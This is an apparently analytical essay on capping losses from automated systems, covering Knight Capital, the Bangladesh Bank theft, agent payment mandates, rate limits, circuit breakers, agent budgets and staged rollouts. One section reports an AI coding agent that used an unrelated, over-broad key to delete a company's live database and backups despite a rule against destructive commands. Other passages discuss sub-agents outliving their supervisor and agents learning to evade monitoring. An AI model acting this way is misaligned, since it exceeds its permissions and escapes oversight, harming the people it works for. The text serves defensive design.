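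After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended shareholdings in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later.

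The staff looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, an automatic stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The rate probably varied, because the fault began on one server and later spread to the others, so the first five minutes may have cost less.

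An enforced cap on the position would have stopped the fault much earlier. The unwanted trades collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit on its gross position (purchases plus short sales). Knight's gross position reached about $6.65 billion, so at an even pace it grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than one second. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the position's value. If software had refused every order that would take the account past $2 million, a 7 per cent loss would have been about $140,000. A few orders already on their way to the exchanges might have added to that, but the total would still have been far smaller than the actual loss.

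No software enforced the limit. PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, showed positions after the trades had happened and relied on people to notice problems. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them by heart. When trading was heavy, its figures were late and inaccurate. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but that account held several kinds of trade, and the staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

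Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had one that shut down certain strategies when their results went past a limit. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether another could send wrong orders for a different reason.

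### What the market access rule requires

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already applied to Knight at the time. In the version printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires brokers to reject three kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance for the total
- orders whose price or size is out of line, either one at a time or added up over a short period
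- orders that look like duplicates.

The rule sets no amounts, so each broker picks thresholds that are "appropriate" for its business. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

A cap on the size of each order would have blocked almost none of Knight's orders on 1 August, because the average trade was for about 100 shares. Knight needed a check on the total or on repeated orders.

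| Check | State of it at Knight | Effect it could have had |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each order | Trades averaged about 100 shares | Almost none |
| Price of each order | A 9.5% price limit that left out orders for the opening auction, including the 212 | Some, in the stocks that moved furthest |
| Orders over a short period | No adequate check on what left the router | Stop within seconds |
| Duplicate orders | No comparison between orders entering and leaving the router | Stop almost at once |
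| Total capital at risk | No firm-wide threshold connected to order entry | Stop at the threshold |

Of these, the comparison between orders entering and leaving looks the easiest to set. A cap on orders per second has to be high enough for a busy morning, and SMARS was built for speed. But if the trades for an order add up to more shares than the customer asked for, something is wrong, however busy the market is. The 212 parent orders led to an average of nearly 19,000 trades each.

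Knight had checks for erroneous orders in its customer interface and its order management system, but they missed the fault because they came before the router. The parent orders were fine when they passed those checks, and the fault multiplied them afterwards.

When the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that these satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of what the fault had cost.

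### Limits on payments

Payment systems cap both the size of a payment and the total sent, but the operators of instant-payment networks mostly set the limit per payment. The Clearing House, which runs the RTP network in the United States, raised its limit to $10 million in February 2025, and the Federal Reserve did the same for its FedNow service that November. Banks can set lower limits for their own customers. A faulty program in a large company's treasury department could still send $10 million several times if the company's bank set no daily limit on the total. People can also get around a per-payment limit by splitting a payment.

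Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers set a maximum for instant payments, which customers can apply per payment or per day. Only the daily limit caps the total a thief with access to the account can send in a day.

Under European rules, a card issuer may let customers make contactless payments of up to €50 without a PIN, but it must also limit either the total spent since the PIN was last entered, to €150, or the number of payments in a row, to five. If the issuer counts payments, someone who finds a lost card can spend up to €250 before needing the PIN. The count restarts each time the owner enters the PIN, so the limit doesn't get in the owner's way.

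In the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, each payment order was checked but the total was not. Fortune (2016) reported that hackers tried to take $951 million that February from Bangladesh Bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They had obtained the login of an employee who used SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment orders.

*How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a Reuters investigation that also appeared in The Daily Star, reports that the hackers sent 35 orders in about four hours on 4 February. The New York Fed rejected all of them because they didn't name the banks that would pass the money on. The hackers added the missing details and resent the orders, and five went through automatically, for a total of $101 million. The New York Fed said afterwards that the orders had been "fully authenticated", according to Fortune's *Here's How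 the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). That was true of each order, because the hackers had used a real login.

The 35 orders were suspicious mainly because there were so many. In the eight months to January, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day, and none of those had been to an individual, whereas most of the 35 were. But the New York Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment, when the money had already left.

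Luck saved most of the rest. Some of the orders named a bank branch whose address included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions, so the staff looked at the orders more closely. In their Reuters investigation, Das and Spicer quoted a person familiar with the matter who called it a "total fluke" that the New York Fed did not pay the whole $951 million.

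A daily limit would have reduced the loss, but only if it was tight. A limit of five orders a day would have let through as many payments as the New York Fed made. If the Fed had held every order after the second until Bangladesh Bank confirmed it, two payments would have gone out, worth about $40 million at the average size of the five it made. A limit on the daily amount would be better, because the size of orders varies widely. But central banks sometimes have good reason to move a very large sum, so the limit would have to delay payments rather than refuse them permanently.

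The delay would also have to last until somebody answered. The New York Fed queried 12 of the orders at the end of that Thursday, but it was almost 4 am on a weekend in Bangladesh, and the hackers had sabotaged the bank's system so that messages did not get through. A rule that released payments when nobody objected within a few hours would have let the hackers' orders through.

Of the $101 million, $20 million went to a bank in Sri Lanka, which cancelled the payment and returned the money at Bangladesh Bank's request, according to Financial Advisor. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared into casinos. Reversing a payment depends on reaching the money before someone withdraws it, so a designer should not count on refunds to reduce the loss a cap allows.

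### How spending mandates for AI agents work

Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reported in late 2026 that Meta's Muse and other AI agents had recently become able to buy things with their users' cards, although the number of purchases was still small. Card networks and technology companies are designing ways for a user to set a budget that the agent cannot change.

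The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Its development has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can shop while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate with the user's conditions, such as a maximum price and a list of shops.
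2. A screen that no language model controls shows these conditions to the user. If the user agrees, the software signs the mandate.
3. When the agent finds something suitable, it draws up a "closed" mandate with the exact price and the name of the shop, and signs it with its own key.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the two mandates. If the purchase meets the conditions, it issues a payment token for it. The card network may check as well.
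5. The shop checks a separate mandate that covers the goods, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

Several parties check the purchase, and none of them has to trust the agent, which AP2 treats as a possible attacker. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows up to $200, the agent spends $199, and the permission expires after an hour. If the agent changed the maximum from $200 to $2,000, the signature would no longer match. The price must also be checked against the limit in ordinary program code, which gives the same answer each time, so a cleverly worded product page cannot cause a language model to allow a higher price.

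The payment token is a second cap. It stands in for the card number and is supposed to work only for the purchase it was issued for. If the payment processor checks the token, a dishonest shop that receives one for a $199 purchase cannot use it to charge $500 the next day.

### The running total is harder to enforce

AP2 distinguishes an "amount range", which caps one payment, from a "budget", which caps the total when an agent may use the same mandate repeatedly. The range is easy to enforce because the two mandates contain everything needed for the check. The budget is harder to enforce because someone also has to keep a record of past spending. If a user allows $300 and the agent has spent $250, a request for another $60 must fail, but the signed mandate contains only the $300 limit.

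A single wallet can track total spending if it handles all the agent's payments. But a user may let the agent pay from several cards or accounts, possibly managed by different companies. If each company counts only the payments it sees, two of them could each allow $300 without counting the other's. AP2's budget rules require someone to track the total, but a designer still has to make sure that every company uses the same total.

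EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework on 1 September 2026 that includes a shared record of what the user has allowed. Shops, banks and others could consult this record before and after each purchase. EMVCo says cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may need such a record. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may be within the budget and the fourth may take the total over it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. The framework was open for comment until the end of September, and nobody has to adopt it yet.

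Mandates for a single purchase have a related weakness. An agent could show the same $200 mandate to five shops at once and spend up to $1,000. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* forbids this and allows the agent to try again only after it has received notice that the first attempt failed. But this relies on the agent to enforce its own limit, which makes little sense in a design that otherwise treats it as a possible attacker. The rule caps spending only if the credential provider also keeps track of the mandates it has seen and refuses to accept one twice. The specification also doesn't cover agents that pass a mandate on to other agents, where the same problem would arise with more copies.

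The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. It doesn't specify a unit for the budget. If a wallet writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another company's software reads the number as dollars, the cap becomes $100,000. The signature would still be valid, and every check would succeed. Anyone who builds on the design should test a purchase just above the limit with every company involved.

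### What the other card schemes add

Mastercard released its own design, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. It adds to Agent Pay, Mastercard's program for registering AI agents before they can pay on its network. agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, the project's public description, lists a range of amounts and approved shops among the conditions that the user's signature protects. The agent's own signed approval for a purchase lasts about five minutes, so a stolen approval soon becomes useless. Software can enforce numerical conditions, such as a cap of $150, but descriptions in words, such as "something reasonably priced", only provide information.

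American Express published a similar framework on 13 October 2026. The customer approves instructions that can include a maximum budget, and the agent receives a digital credential in place of the card number (ABC Money, *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked*, 2026). American Express can then compare the purchase with the instructions before it goes through. The company said nobody was using the framework in live payments yet.

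Visa has a framework called Intelligent Commerce and a Trusted Agent Protocol that helps shops verify who an agent is and what it may do. Rai (2026), in *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules*, reports that Visa's head in India described both at a conference in October. Identifying the agent helps people find out later who made a mistake, but it does not limit how much the agent can spend. To limit spending, someone also has to compare the purchase with the user's budget.

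All these designs cover only payments that go through them. An online shop that uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is required to refuse an agent's purchase without a mandate only if both sides have switched on the AP2 extension. Users can also type their card number into an AI assistant, which then pays like any other customer. Mint reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking such purchases, but executives at other large banks thought it would be difficult or impossible to recognise the bots and shut them out.

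Until banks can do so, a separate card with a low limit is the safer choice. If a user gives an agent a $300 prepaid card that can't be topped up, the card company refuses any spending beyond $300, whether or not the shop knows about mandates and however many copies of the agent are running. The card's balance tracks the total spent, and the agent has no access to that record.

### Who pays for a loss within the cap

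A cap does not determine who bears a loss below it. If an agent with a $300 budget buys the wrong shoes for $180, the purchase passes every check. The shop has delivered what the agent ordered, and the bank has paid a valid request.

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card purchases to $50, but a purchase does not normally count as unauthorised if the cardholder gave the buyer permission to use the card. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that had permission to buy shoes and chose badly. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* predicts that disputes will depend on whether anyone can prove what the user allowed. Banks often cannot prove this. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) noted in November that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer had authorised.

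Signed mandates record what the user approved and what the agent bought, so they would help prove that a user who set a $300 budget did not approve spending $350. But AP2 does not set rules for settling disputes and lets the payment networks decide who is liable. For the $180 shoes, the mandate may only prove that the agent stayed within its budget, which helps the shop more than the user.

American Express has gone further and promised future protection from charges caused by an agent's error, though it has not yet published the full terms. The protection will only cover registered agents that send in the customer's approved instructions, and customers will first have to try to return the goods where they can. Claims may also fail if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. Customers who want to rely on this protection would have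 to tell the agent exactly what to buy. For vaguer requests, they would be safer with a budget they can afford to lose.

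## Limiting the rate and resources of software and AI agents

A spending cap does not stop an AI agent from deleting files, sending emails or overloading a server, because the agent can do these things without making a payment. Operators therefore also limit how often a program may act and how much computing it may use. These limits work well against faults that repeat, but they do little when a single action causes all the damage. In 2026, for example, one command from an AI agent deleted a company's live database together with its backups.

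### How a token bucket works

The token bucket needs very little record-keeping. For each bucket, the software stores the number of tokens left and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, the software follows four steps:

1. It works out how much time has passed since the last update and adds r tokens for each minute.
2. It discards any tokens above the bucket's capacity, b.
3. If at least one token is left, it removes one and lets the request through.
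4. If not, it refuses the request or holds it until the next token arrives.

Suppose an agent sends emails through a bucket that holds 20 tokens and refills at 10 a minute. The agent has been idle, so the bucket is full. At 9:00 a fault makes it send emails as fast as it can. Twenty go out at once and empty the bucket. A new token then arrives every six seconds, and the agent sends one email each time. By 9:05 it has sent 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 emails. Without the limit, it would have sent 3,000 at ten emails a second.

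The same ceiling of 70 applies to any five-minute period, because the bucket never holds more than 20 tokens. In general, a period of t minutes can contain at most b + r·t actions, the limit used in the loss inequality.

Many simpler limits count requests and reset the count at the start of each minute. If the limit is 60 a minute, a program can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The server then receives 120 requests in two seconds, although neither minute's count exceeds 60.

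A sliding window avoids this. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between AI agents and the company whose language model they use. The program records the time of every request. Once it has counted the permitted number in the past minute, it holds further requests until the oldest of those is more than a minute old. No 60-second period can then contain more requests than the limit, whenever it starts.

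A badly set token bucket can let through as many requests in a minute as the counter that resets. With b = 60 and r = 60, a program can use the 60 stored tokens plus the 60 that arrive during the next minute, again making 120 requests. To keep every minute at 60 or below, b and r must add up to no more than 60, so allowing larger bursts requires a lower steady rate. For example, a burst of 10 allows a steady rate of at most 50 a minute.

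Actions can also use different numbers of tokens. If reading a file uses one token and deleting a file uses ten, a full bucket of 20 allows 20 reads or two deletions. This helps when some actions do more damage than others, provided the designer can estimate the difference. The designer can ban an action by requiring more tokens for it than the bucket can hold.

### Whose requests to count together

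The designer must also decide which requests share a bucket. An access key is a secret code a program sends to show it may use a service, and one account often has several.

| One bucket for each | Useful when | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | A thief uses one stolen key from many computers | An owner with ten keys has ten allowances |
| Account | One customer has several keys | A customer with several accounts has several allowances |
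| Network address | Requests arrive without a valid key | A program on many servers has many allowances, while a whole office may share one |
| Tool | Some tools can do more damage than others | A different tool may have the same effect |
| Organisation | Many agents work for one company | One faulty agent can use up everyone's allowance |

Designers can combine several of these limits, so that a request has to pass every one that applies to it. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, specifies a gateway, or checkpoint, between AI agents and a company's data. It calls for limits by key and by network address, and recommends quotas by tool and by organisation.

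For example, a company that runs 40 agents, each with its own key, might allow 30 deletions an hour per key and 100 for the whole company. The company-wide limit caps the damage if one bad instruction reaches every agent, and the limit per key stops one faulty agent from using up the company's allowance. Someone could still get around both limits by opening many accounts.

Shared limits can also cause failures. On 15 April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started 11 coding agents at once on a single key, and three failed partway through when their connections broke. Each of the three had already used about 45,000 text tokens, which are the word fragments that language models read and write, not the tokens in a bucket. The service had enough capacity for all 11 agents, and the researchers believe all would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

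The team then tested its program with simulated agents. When ten or more competed for the same service, between 72 and 100 per cent failed without coordination, compared with at most 18 per cent when the program spaced out their requests and repeated the ones that failed. Limiting only the number of simultaneous requests left a failure rate of 82 per cent in one test, because the agents still gave up when the service refused a request. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they could not recover from, so the program would probably help less with agents that already wait and try again. Still, a service that refuses a request should also state when to repeat it, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, because the limit can otherwise destroy hours of work.

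### Keeping one fault from spreading

A rate limit protects a component from too many requests, while a software circuit breaker protects the rest of the system from a component that has stopped working. The breaker lets calls through while closed, refuses them while open, and allows a trial call while half-open.

Refusing calls helps because waiting requests take up capacity. A travel assistant, for example, might work on up to 100 requests at a time and receive ten a second, half of which need a weather service. If the weather service stops answering, each request that needs it waits 30 seconds before giving up. Five of these requests arrive every second, so after about 20 seconds they occupy all 100 places, and the assistant cannot answer anyone, including customers who only want a train time. With an open breaker, the weather requests fail immediately, so the assistant can keep answering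 the others.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 reports of failures in systems that combine several AI components. In eight of the ten incidents involving timeouts, one slow tool cut the work done by the whole system by 60 to 80 per cent within minutes.

The breaker's settings determine which faults it detects. The one Agyemang and colleagues built opens if at least half of the last 20 requests failed. It then refuses all requests for ten seconds before allowing one trial request. Because it uses a proportion, it can detect a service that fails every other time, which a breaker that opens only after five failures in a row would miss.

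Paul and Nandy tried to measure how much breakers help. They built a test system with six components, including a document search, a language model and a program that coordinated the work. They then introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their reports, and ran each 100 times with and without each protective device. The breakers opened after five failures in 30 seconds. On average, a fault reached 3.8 components without breakers and 0.4 with them. An average of 0.4 means that the fault did not spread in at least 60 per cent of the runs with breakers.

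I trust the direction of this result more than its size. The researchers tested one system, outside live use, with faults they designed. They report that no single device dealt with more than 40 per cent of the failure types, so the fall from 3.8 to 0.4 probably describes the faults that breakers suit rather than all 23. A system with more components, or with agents that start other agents, could behave quite differently.

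Circuit breakers can miss failures in AI components. A breaker can count a server crash because the server returns an error or nothing at all. But a language model that receives the wrong documents returns a fluent wrong answer, and the call still registers as successful. About half of the incidents that Paul and Nandy collected were silent in this way. People took 4.2 days on average to notice them, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

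In one of these incidents, a company's search software began indexing documents with a new model while still processing users' questions with the old one. The average similarity score between questions and the documents found for them dropped from 0.78 to 0.41. The system answered from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that breakers also react to poor quality. In their test system, a check between the search and the language model required an average similarity of at least 0.62. If the scores were comparable, the same threshold would have caught the company's fault on the first day. But quality checks missed 27 per cent of silent faults in the tests, so they make such faults rarer but don't limit the harm a missed fault can cause.

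Giving each component separate resources comes closer to setting a bound on failure. The researchers gave every component its own share of memory, connections and permitted requests, so a faulty tool could use up only its own share. The proportion of requests that a fault affected fell from 78 to 28 per cent, while peak memory use rose by 18 per cent. Separate resources do not stop a component from passing bad data to the next one, which may use that data without exceeding its own share.

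### Budgets and lifetimes for AI agents

AI agents can waste a lot of computing by repeating a step that cannot succeed. The runaway agent in *SPOQ* ran the same installation command more than 100 times, although the software was already installed. Paul and Nandy report a much more expensive loop, in which a tool kept returning malformed data and the system kept retrying without waiting longer between attempts. This cost $2,400 over a weekend. If the loop ran at a steady rate for 60 hours, it cost $40 an hour, and a $100 cap would have stopped it after two and a half hours.

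Operators can cap several of an agent's resources:

- **Text tokens.** *SPOQ* recommends a budget of 50,000 tokens read and 10,000 written for a standard task. At the prices it lists for its most expensive model, the full budget costs $1.50, a tenth of what the runaway agent used.
- **Money.** A cap on text tokens limits spending only if the agent cannot change models. In the same price list, the most expensive model costs 60 times as much per token as the cheapest. A project that mixes models therefore needs a cap in dollars too, and the cap should include anything the agent can rent, such as extra servers.
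- **Running time.** The default in *SPOQ* is 30 minutes per task. This ends a task that is stuck, but an agent can do a great deal in half an hour.
- **Tool calls.** *SPOQ* allows three attempts at an installation and stops an agent that runs the same command five times. An agent that changes the command slightly each time could get past the second rule, so a plain limit on the number of calls is safer.
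- **Sub-agents.** Some agents can start others to share the work, and each new one can use resources of its own.

There is little evidence on costs. The figures in *SPOQ* come from one incident and an extrapolation from it to agents that fail in parallel. The $2,400 loop also comes from a single report, though that amount was actually billed. Together they show that such losses happen, but they are too few to show how often.

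A budget also has to count use before it happens, or the agent can exceed it. Agyemang and colleagues count text tokens from the language model's responses, after the agent has used them, so an agent with 1,000 tokens left can make one more call that uses 20,000. As with a shared spending cap, the operator can prevent this by limiting the length of each call and setting aside that many tokens before the call starts.

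When an agent reaches its limit, their program saves the agent's state before stopping it. This is worth copying. If staff can look at the saved work, raise the limit and continue, a false alarm delays them by a few minutes, so they can set a much tighter limit than if every stop meant starting again.

Sub-agents need a shared limit too. Suppose every agent may start three others. The first starts three, they start nine, and after five rounds there are 364 agents, none of which has broken the rule. A ceiling on the number running at once prevents this. The operator can also require each agent to fund its sub-agents from its own token budget. An agent with 100,000 text tokens could then give 20,000 to each of four sub-agents and keep 20,000. The agent and all its descendants can use only 100,000 tokens in total, however many rounds follow.

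Sub-agents can also keep running unnoticed after an operator stops the supervising agent that started them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this problem and recommends three controls. A supervisor that shuts down should signal its sub-agents to do the same. Every agent should shut down automatically after a set time. The platform should also cap the number of sub-agents, their request rate and their resource use, in case some keep running anyway.

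The time limit is the most dependable of the three for ending an orphaned agent, since a supervisor that crashes may never send the signal. It also gives T in the loss inequality a value, such as 60 minutes for an agent limited to one hour.

But the limit fails if each sub-agent gets a fresh hour. An agent could start a successor in its 59th minute, the successor could do the same, and the chain could continue indefinitely. A sub-agent should therefore expire no later than the agent that started it. Its access keys should expire at the same time, so that a process that keeps running can no longer access the company's data.

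Reid and colleagues base these controls on a research review and industry consultations, not on an experiment. The reasoning is sound and the controls are cheap, but nobody has yet measured how much harm they prevent.

### When a single action does the damage

All the limits so far depend on harm building up over many actions, but in the spring of 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database to a single action. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent found a login that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

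The agent needed an access key for this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to add and remove web addresses. He said he did not know that it also allowed every other operation at Railway, including deletion. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so one command deleted both, which Crane said took nine seconds.

Much of this comes from one side of a dispute, but Railway has confirmed the main points. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) states that an agent used a long-lived, account-wide key to delete a live database, and that such deletions took effect immediately and could not be undone.

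No rate limit that allows any deletions would have prevented this loss. Even a token bucket that holds one token and never refills would have let the command through. In the terms of the loss inequality, one agent took one action, so the loss was h, the most harm that one action can do, which here was the loss of the entire database and its backups. A budget or a time limit would not have stopped the command either, because it ran quickly and cost almost nothing.

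Instructions did not stop the model. When Crane asked for an explanation, it generated text that included a rule against destructive commands, quoted from its instructions, and a statement that it had guessed. Such text is poor evidence of why the model acted as it did, but if the quotation is accurate, the rule was in place and nothing enforced it.

To limit this kind of loss, the operator has to make h smaller. Several changes would have done so:

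- If the key had worked only for web addresses, the agent could have deleted some addresses but no data.
- If the backups had been somewhere the key could not reach, PocketOS would have lost only the changes made since the last backup.
- If the deletion had taken effect after a delay, staff could have cancelled it.

Crane also complained that Railway had not asked anyone to type "DELETE" to confirm. I doubt this would have helped much, because an agent can type the word as easily as a person. To limit an agent, a confirmation has to come from someone other than the agent.

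Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes that customers delete on its website, and customers can undo the deletion during that time, Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. The command that the agent used bypassed this delay. The bound failed because it was not enforced on the route that automated programs normally use.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to that route. It is also reconsidering how much a single key should be able to do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. PocketOS got its data back. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so the recovery should not count as a safeguard.

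A delay on deletion turns a permanent loss into a temporary one only if somebody notices before the delay ends. PocketOS noticed at once because its product stopped working. If an agent deletes an archive that people open once a month, 48 hours will probably pass before anyone notices. A delay on deletion also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites every customer's record with wrong values. To recover from that, the company needs older copies that the agent cannot change.

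#### Drafts and approvals

Zhu and colleagues generalise the idea of a delay by specifying that an agent's request to change data normally produces only a draft, which takes effect only after a person approves it. An administrator can let certain tools act without approval, but that permission should expire after a set time.

Tools that could do great damage, such as permanent deletion, can require an extra check before they run. The server summarizes what the action would affect, then calculates a code from the action, its details and the summary. The agent must include this code in its request. If the agent gets a code for deleting a test volume but then sends a request to delete the live one, the code does not match and the server refuses. The data may also change while a drafted action waits for approval. With an optional second check, the server refuses the action if this has happened,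 and the agent has to start again.

The specification also lets a client attach a unique number to each change it intends to make. If the same number arrives twice, the server returns the earlier result without repeating the action. An agent that retries a payment 100 times with the same number therefore pays once. If a fault makes it create a new number for every attempt, it pays 100 times, so these numbers can supplement a rate limit but not replace it.

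The researchers checked that their software follows the specification, but they did not show that it prevents accidents. The design also assumes that agents can reach the data only through the gateway. At PocketOS, the agent found a working key in a file, and a gateway would have made no difference if that key had let the agent bypass it.

Human approval is also limited by how fast people can review. If 20 agents each produce 15 drafts an hour and a careful review takes two minutes, the company needs ten people who do nothing else. With fewer, the reviewers will start to approve drafts without reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person and slowing or pausing agents when the queue grows too long. They also suggest adding requests known to be bad to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. It makes sense to save human approval for actions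 that nobody can undo and let agents carry out the rest within ordinary limits.

#### What read-only access leaves open

An agent that only needs to look things up should not be able to change anything. Read-only access eliminates the harm from deletion, as long as the agent cannot get another agent to delete things for it. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to accept requests from other agents as legitimate. They recommend checking at every step whether the person behind the original request had permission, and giving each agent narrower rights than the one before it.

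Read-only access also does not protect secrets, because an agent that can read every customer record can put them all into one message. The operator can reduce h by limiting how much a single request returns. Zhu and colleagues do this by capping the period a query may cover and hiding sensitive fields. An agent that can see only the past seven days of orders, without card numbers or home addresses, can leak only that much at a time. The operator should also cap the total the agent may read, because it could otherwise collect the whole database one week at a time.

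### Halting a whole population of agents

Budgets and permissions apply to one operator's agents. When many agents trade with each other, each can stay within its limits while the group still fails. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes halts for such groups, with stronger responses as the danger grows.

The researchers imagine agents that buy and sell services in a controlled market, with checkpoints between the market and the outside world. Besides a jump in transactions or a group of agents taking over a resource, monitoring software would watch for other warning signs, such as:

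- unusual swings in the market
- agents producing new tools unusually fast
- one agent creating many others
- a sudden jump in the agents' success on standard test tasks.

The operator's mildest measure would be to raise transaction costs, and its most severe would be to pause all non-essential activity. Between these, it could isolate agents whose abilities appeared to be growing too quickly and put strict quotas on their resources. In an emergency, it could also switch off whole classes of functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

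A full stop is so disruptive that an operator will hesitate to trigger it on weak evidence. Starting with a milder response, such as a temporary slowdown, causes little disruption if the alarm is false and gives people time to investigate.

Higher fees limit only agents whose money can run out. If an agent has $100 and each transaction costs one cent, it can make 10,000 transactions. At ten cents it can make 1,000, so the fee caps the number of transactions. An agent with access to a large company account might just pay the higher price.

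This proposal has not been field-tested, and it lists the signals to watch without giving thresholds for them. Thresholds will be hard to choose because transactions between shopping agents would also jump on the first day of a sale. A low threshold will repeatedly halt the market for no good reason, while a high one may halt it too late. US exchanges had decades of price records when they revised their thresholds after 2010, but there is no comparable record for markets of AI agents.

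Someone also needs the power to halt all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that belong to one organisation, agents of several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can already halt its own agents, and a group of organisations could agree on a halt in advance. On the open internet, agents stopped on one platform could continue on another, much as orders moved to other exchanges when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading on 6 May 2010.

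Stopping the agents cleanly is a separate problem. An agent may have passed work to others, which may have passed it on again, so the operator needs a record of every task under way. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for this tracking and for a way to resume safely if the halt turns out to have been unnecessary. It does not specify which activity counts as essential. An agent halfway through a hospital's drug order, for example, should probably finish. The operator would have to decide such cases beforehand, because nobody has time to review thousands of agents one by one during an emergency.

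The proposal would also hide details of the monitoring from the agents, so that they cannot plan around it. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, and traders have learned to act before a halt. Secrecy should make this harder at first, but after months in the market, agents could learn what tends to set off a halt. Their owners would also have trouble preparing for a rule that is kept secret from them.

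Simulations could answer some of these questions before anyone builds such a market. Researchers could introduce faults into a simulated population and measure how often the halt stops harmless activity and how much harm still occurs after a justified halt. They should pay particular attention to delays, which made the halt in Mohammadi's simulation almost useless.

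## Releasing changes in stages

A rate limit restricts how often a running program acts, but a faulty update can break every machine that installs it. On 19 July 2024, a single file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Software companies guard against this with staged rollouts, which keep n in the loss inequality small until they know a new version works. CrowdStrike used staged rollouts, but apparently not for the kind of file that caused the crashes.

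### How a staged rollout works

Suppose an app has 10 million users and its developer wants to release a new version. A typical rollout has five steps:

1. The developer chooses a first group, often called a canary, of perhaps 1,000 users.
2. Only this group gets the new version. Everyone else keeps the old one.
3. The developer waits, say for two hours, and compares health measures such as crashes, error messages and response times between the two groups.
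4. If the measures stay within limits set beforehand, the release widens to 1 per cent of users, then to 10, 50 and 100 per cent, with another wait before each step.
5. If a measure goes outside its limit, the system stops the release, returns everyone to the old version and alerts the staff.

A staged release limits a fault's reach to the users who have the new version when the fault shows up. A fault that shows up in the first group affects 1,000 people, while one that shows up only at the 10 per cent stage affects a million.

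Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of many websites, releases software this way several times a day. *Code Orange* (2025) explains that a new version first handles the traffic of the company's own employees, then the traffic of a growing percentage of customers, starting with those who don't pay. Each team decides in advance what counts as failure, how long to wait and what to do if a step fails. If one does, the system automatically starts returning to the old version.

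Automatically returning to the old version shortens T, because nobody has to find the cause of the fault first. But the old version must still be able to run. If the new version has already converted users' data to a format the old one cannot read, switching back may do more damage than leaving the new version running.

Waiting can also do harm. In the example, half of the users get the new version only after eight hours. The delay hardly matters for a new button, but if the update closes a security hole, attackers have eight more hours to use it.

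### How many users the first group needs

Suppose a fault hits a share f of users at random, and n users have the new version. Each user escapes the fault with probability 1 − f, so all n escape it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one of them meets the fault is

**1 − (1 − f)^n**

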